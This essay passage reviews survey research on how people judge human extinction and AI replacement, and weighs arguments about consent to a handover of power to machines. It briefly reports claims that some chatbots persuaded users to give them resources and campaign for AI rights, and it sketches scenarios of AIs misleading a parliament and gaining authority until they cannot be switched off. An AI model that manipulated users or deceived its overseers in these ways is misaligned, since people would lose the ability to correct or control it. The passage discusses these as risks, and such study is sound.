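*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) surveyed 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and the University of Oxford's students. In a sample of 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad. They were less sure of the reasoning behind the total view, that an extra happy person makes the world better. Their average answer on that question was 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint.

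The main experiments tested Parfit's prediction that most people would think the last few deaths matter least, using a catastrophe that killed 80% of people instead of 99%. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, 80% dying and everyone dying. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which gap was larger, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and everyone dying. If they chose the gap between 80% and everyone, the researchers counted them as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Different groups read different versions:

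| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further information | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – |
| People become unable to have children, but nobody dies | 47% | 29% | – |
| People die, with a reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% | – |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants will live in a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

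Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and overlook the long term. The zebra result fits this explanation, since most of us find it easier to think of zebras as a species than as individuals with lives to lose. The sterilisation result also fits, but it is less secure. In Britain, the sterilisation scenario doubled the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, while the smaller American rise narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Even in Britain, slightly more than half of the participants didn't find the end of all births uniquely bad. This scenario resembles that of the childless last generation, except that the sterilised people had no choice.

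The reminder about the long term may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted, though half of the British participants who read it still weren't persuaded. The utopia had a much larger effect. People in the first American sample expected the future to be only a little better than the present, and those who expected a better future also judged extinction to be worse. Many people therefore seem to care about later generations once they have reason to think those generations will live well.

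The percentages leave out participants who ranked the three outcomes in some other order. They made up 17% of the British participants and a third of the Oxford students in the groups that received no further information. Some of those left out may have thought it better for everyone to die than for a fifth of us to survive in the ruins.

The researchers separately questioned people who work on reducing existential risk, who consistently found extinction uniquely bad. Members of the public who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were also more likely to judge it this way. These results don't show that people agree with Parfit once they think carefully. People choose to work on extinction because they already think it matters, and someone can be good at trick questions without being right about ethics.

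### A priority, but not the top one

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, report four studies in the United States and one in China. Three of the studies asked people how they would judge human extinction within the next hundred years. Across those three, 66% to 70% called it bad, 7% to 9% called it good, and 21% to 27% called it neither. The Chinese answers were much like the American ones.

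Most participants imagined a catastrophe that killed everybody and caused great suffering, so they were partly condemning the process of going extinct. But on average they also thought extinction would be bad even if nobody suffered. We know less about the quarter who said it would be neither good nor bad. Some may believe that only the suffering matters, while others may not have cared much about something they didn't expect to live to see.

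The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought the chance would have to reach 30% before preventing extinction became society's highest priority. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%. On the total view, these thresholds are extraordinarily high. They make more sense if people mainly count the deaths of those now alive and compare them with the harm that poverty and illness do every year.

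The answers also depended heavily on the question. When the researchers mentioned no other issues, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority, and the median participant would have spent 11% of the world's income on it. When another sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. But its rank varied more than it would have if everybody had ranked the issues at random, so many people must have put extinction near the top of the list and many others near the bottom.

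Coleman and colleagues then tried to lower this threshold. Before asking about extinction, they asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Considering the smaller disaster made extinction look worse, and the median threshold for extinction fell from 20% to 9.5%. But these participants gave preventing extinction almost the same priority relative to other issues as everyone else did. In another study, a short course in multiplying the chance of a disaster by the harm it would do didn't change people's priorities either.

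The researchers infer that people don't base their priorities mainly on how likely they think extinction is. They may be right, but the experiment with the city is weak evidence for it. Three-quarters of the people who hadn't considered the city set a bar above their own estimate of the risk, and so did 63% of those who had. So the exercise could have changed which was higher for only about one person in eight. If each of those people had raised the priority they gave to preventing extinction by a full point on the seven-point scale, the average would have risen by about 0.12. The actual rise was 0.10, and the study was too small to distinguish a change of that size from chance.

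All the American participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, gave the same survey about AI to 1,510 Prolific users and to a more representative sample of 1,099 Americans. The Prolific users saw less risk in AI, and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, politics and similar factors. They were also less religious. Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction from any cause, so we can't correct their figures directly from this survey, but the public may be more worried than their participants were.

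### From extinction to replacement

These experiments concern human extinction, not what might follow it. Coleman and colleagues found that people's main reasons for calling extinction bad were the loss of all human progress, our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. Successors could preserve much of the progress, but a violent takeover would be just as painful. Whether they could satisfy the duty to future generations depends on whether those generations have to be human.

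The utopia experiment leaves the same question open. Participants read that if everyone died, all human knowledge and culture would be lost forever, which needn't be true if machines survive us. Researchers could repeat the experiment but say that happy machines would inherit the culture and the utopia after everyone died. If far fewer than 77% then found extinction uniquely bad, we would know that many people had been worried about losing the good future rather than losing humans.

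The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to animals and AI, has asked something closer to this. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, included the question "Which universe is the better one", an idea they took from a tweet. One possible answer was a universe without humans. But the wording leaves open what else that universe contains, so one person might picture contented robots and another only lifeless matter. The institute has also asked Americans to predict life alongside sentient AI. *World Making for a Future with Sentient AI* analyses 2,401 sets of answers, but these predictions are about how people would treat AIs, such as exploiting their labour or campaigning for their rights.

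Many people might not believe even a clear description of flourishing successors. In PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, Lucius Caviola says that only about 23% of ordinary people think AI could be conscious even in principle. In a representative sample, Pauketat and colleagues found that 35% thought sentient AI was possible, 25% thought it wasn't, and 40% weren't sure. On either figure, most people would have to imagine something they doubt could exist. Someone who rejected a world of happy machines might be doing so because she assumed the machines weren't conscious.

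*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that 59% of the public agreed that AIs with experiences would be more dangerous to humanity than AIs without them, while 14% disagreed. Philosophers who would accept successors usually insist that they be conscious, so most of the public sees the kind of machine these philosophers favor as the more dangerous kind.

It is less clear how many people want to ban such machines. In the Sentience Institute's representative sample, 66% of those with an opinion supported a ban on developing sentient AI. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, only 31% of the public agreed with outright government bans and 41% disagreed, which puts support at 43% among those who took a side. The surveys used different wording and samples, so neither figure is a firm measure of what people want.

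### What people want done about AI

Recent polls give much better evidence about who people want in charge. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, about eight in ten Americans said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) also reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

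So most Americans reject what Rudolf L calls control successionism, at least for now. This doesn't mean they would object to sharing the universe with machines or want AI research to end. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), about half of Americans disagreed with the claim that creating AI would be wrong no matter what the benefits, and two-thirds expected AI to help humanity go beyond its current limits.

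The polls also show the gap between fear and priorities that Coleman and colleagues found. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, of whom 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction chose two other issues. The headline is a little unfair to them, because a woman who can't pay her rent may put the cost of living first and still care whether humanity survives. She may also doubt that her vote could do anything about it.

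The share who expect AI to kill everyone varies a lot between surveys. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports 48% in 2023, when 63% also supported a ban on AI that is smarter than humans. Jain's 27% doesn't show that Americans have become less worried since then, because the two surveys differed in their respondents and in how the question was asked.

### Force or trickery

Kulveit thinks the public's wishes are enough to make replacement illegitimate. In the appendix to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he gives an argument that runs roughly like this:

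1. Most people want their children to inherit the future.
2. Replacement would deny them this.
3. So the main ways to bring it about are force and trickery.
4. Neither would make it right.

He cites no survey for the first step, but the evidence supports it fairly well. Coleman and colleagues found that a duty to protect future generations was among the most common reasons people gave for thinking extinction bad, and eight in ten Americans want AI kept under human control. The argument doesn't require everyone to feel this way. The 7% to 9% who think extinction would be good can decide not to have children, but they can't decide that for other people.

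The third step is weaker, because people can change their minds for good reasons, as in Torres's case of an AI that honestly persuades everyone to stop having children. But honest persuasion is hard to tell from dishonest persuasion. Kulveit warns that becoming better at persuading people is not the same as becoming better at moral philosophy. He says some versions of ChatGPT have already persuaded users to give them resources and to campaign for AI rights. If an AI convinced us to leave the world to AIs, we should be as suspicious as we would be of a patient's will that left everything to the nurse who helped write it. The patient may really have wanted that, but a court would want evidence from someone who stood to gain nothing.

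Kulveit also argues that people now alive have no right to make an extinction-level decision for everyone who might live later, and that it would betray the ancestors who struggled to get us here. The appeal to ancestors is weak by itself. Many of our ancestors wanted us to keep their religion and obey their kings, and few people think we wronged them by stopping. On a person-affecting view, people who will never exist can't complain about extinction either.

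Christiano's reason for caution is better, since we can delay a handover but can't undo one that goes badly. Kulveit himself leaves room for a later handover. He thinks people could become much wiser, individually and together, and that choosing to hand over power then, after careful thought, would be quite different from stumbling into it. But he doesn't say how we would know we had become wise enough, and someone who never wanted a handover could always say we hadn't.

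### Would people have voted for the present?

Hanson claims that people would have voted down most past progress if they had foreseen it, which counts against giving the public a veto. His examples are nuclear power and, more recently, human genetic engineering. He concludes that if change has been good overall, this is partly because people didn't know what the future would bring.

This point has some merit. Nobody voted on the Industrial Revolution, and if every great change had needed everyone's agreement, any landowner could have blocked the railways. The Sentience Institute's work also supports Hanson's suspicion that people object to strange descendants as well as dangerous machines. In 2023, Pauketat and colleagues found strong support for banning AI-enhanced humans and general opposition to uploading minds into computers.

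But other results don't fit his claim that a frightened public blocks any future it can see. Americans have had nearly four years to get used to chatbots, and most want to slow AI down, not stop it. Nuclear power is also a less clear example than he suggests, since the French saw the same future and built enough reactors to supply most of their electricity. And only 6% of voters treat AI as a leading issue, so politicians have little reason to fear losing an election over it.

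Hanson also judges the old votes by how things turned out for us. A handloom weaver who voted against the power loom would have been right about his own wages, even though his great-grandchildren could afford more shirts. He might have accepted that trade if someone had explained it, because the gains went to people he would have cared about. If machines replace us, the gains may go to beings the voters have no wish to benefit, and the voters' great-grandchildren may not exist. Carlsmith's reply about the ancient Greeks applies here too. We can say our ancestors would have been wrong to refuse the modern world, but the machines' approval of our disappearance would tell us very little about whether we should have agreed to it.

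A mistaken veto is also usually easier to correct. Countries that gave up nuclear power, for example, can build reactors again, at some cost. So Hanson gives a good reason not to demand prior consent for every large change, but a much weaker reason to do without it when the change is permanent and takes away people's lives or their chance to have descendants.

### A handover in small steps

Suppose the handover takes two hundred years. Most couples decide to have one child or none. Ministries and courts give more and more of their work to AIs, which do it better, and voters keep re-electing the governments that allow this. Parliaments grant the AIs rights because people have come to like and respect them. In the end, a few million humans live comfortably in a civilisation run by machines.

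Kulveit's argument is weak against this case, because nobody was forced or tricked, and people who wanted their children to inherit something were free to have children. Hanson's argument is strongest here, because most great changes have happened this way. Each generation can see how the last step turned out before taking the next, and older people who are shocked by the result needn't have a veto over younger people who like it.

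People can agree to every step without ever agreeing to the outcome. If each generation hands over to AIs a tenth of the decisions it still makes, humans will make about a third of their original share after ten generations and about an eighth after twenty. A generation that would have refused to hand over everything might find each of these steps reasonable. It might also have good reason to take them, since a ministry that refused to use AIs might do its job worse than one that used them, and voters would complain.

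Chin and colleagues describe what people would need to keep if such steps were to remain voluntary. They must be able to set and change their goals. They need a working "control loop", meaning they can find out what is happening, decide what to do and do it. They also need enough power to overcome obstacles, and the institutions that act for them must have roughly the same goals as they do. A parliament could keep its right to vote and still lose most of this. For example, it couldn't easily find out that AIs were misleading it if all its information came from them, and it couldn't dismiss them if nobody else knew how to run the power grid.

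Control can also disappear without passing to anybody. Chin and colleagues point out that people may lose it because AI disrupts the arrangements they depend on, or because they can no longer come together to choose a goal. They also cite a 2025 paper by Kulveit and others, which describes how the economy, culture and the state could each drift away from what people want as AI changes the incentives. In that case, the objection to the slow handover would be that nobody had made a decision the public could have rejected, rather than that somebody had tricked them.

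One remedy is to ask for consent again at each stage, while people can still withdraw it. Voters could require that human officials stay able to run essential services themselves, and that any transfer of authority lapse unless a later parliament renews it. This would be expensive, and more so if competing countries didn't do the same. It might also fail, because people may not recognise their last chance to turn back until it has passed.

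Even a perfectly voluntary extinction would leave some people unhappy. Suppose that 95% of humanity happily dwindles away and the other 5% want to keep having children. The majority may leave its own property to machines, but not the minority's share of the Earth. It also can't settle by vote whether other people's families should end, the way it can settle who governs a country for the next few years.

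### A handover by a few companies

In the fast version, three or four companies take only a couple of years to build systems that can do nearly all work. Each gives its system authority over more of its business because the others are doing so, and governments that depend on these companies for defence and tax revenue allow it. Most people find out when it is too late to object.

Kulveit's argument applies fully to this case, and Hanson's gives the companies much less support than they might hope for. Earlier inventors also changed the world without asking, but those changes generally spread over decades, and the people who disliked them were still there to strike, vote, pass factory laws and sometimes win. People would have no such opportunity if a handover took only two years and nobody could switch the new systems off.

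AI companies can't treat the use of their products as consent, even though hundreds of millions of people use them. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan her holiday has agreed only to that service, and she can't agree to anything on behalf of people who have never used one. Companies can't treat public silence as permission either. In 2023, according to *Public opinion on AI safety*, only 23% of American adults trusted AI companies to put safety before profits, and 27% trusted an AI's creators to keep control of current and future versions. Coleman and colleagues' participants thought governments were better able than companies to reduce the risk of extinction, though they rated their own power to do so lowest of all.

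A better defence is that rivals would do the same thing with less care. If that were true, it might justify a company in building a dangerous system to prevent something worse, just as a driver may break the speed limit to get a dying man to hospital. But the company would still owe the public an account of what it was doing, and would have to stop once the emergency was over. The emergency also wouldn't justify a permanent handover if a temporary one would be enough to avert the danger.

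Approval from an elected government would make a fast handover only a little more legitimate. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so if their government agreed to let machines take over, the other 96% would have had no say. The Chinese participants in Coleman and colleagues' study were about as likely as the Americans to think extinction would be bad, and there is no obvious reason to give their opinion less weight because the data centres are in the United States.

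The question of consent also applies to the pace of AI development. The Los Angeles Times reports that even the leaders of companies building the most advanced AI have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, and that President Trump has resisted because he fears losing ground to China. By asking for regulation, these leaders accept, at least in public, that the pace isn't theirs alone to set. A government doesn't fully control the pace either if it sets it according to what its rivals are doing.

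Some people would object to a slowdown as well. On Bostrom's assumptions, a dying woman might want superintelligence built as soon as possible, and nobody needs her consent to delay it. At any pace, some people will live or die with a decision they opposed. Her claim is serious, and it is a good reason to delay no longer than necessary. But people who refuse to hurry are declining to take a risk for her benefit, while people who launch without asking would impose that risk on everyone else, including others who are just as ill and would rather leave the world to their grandchildren.
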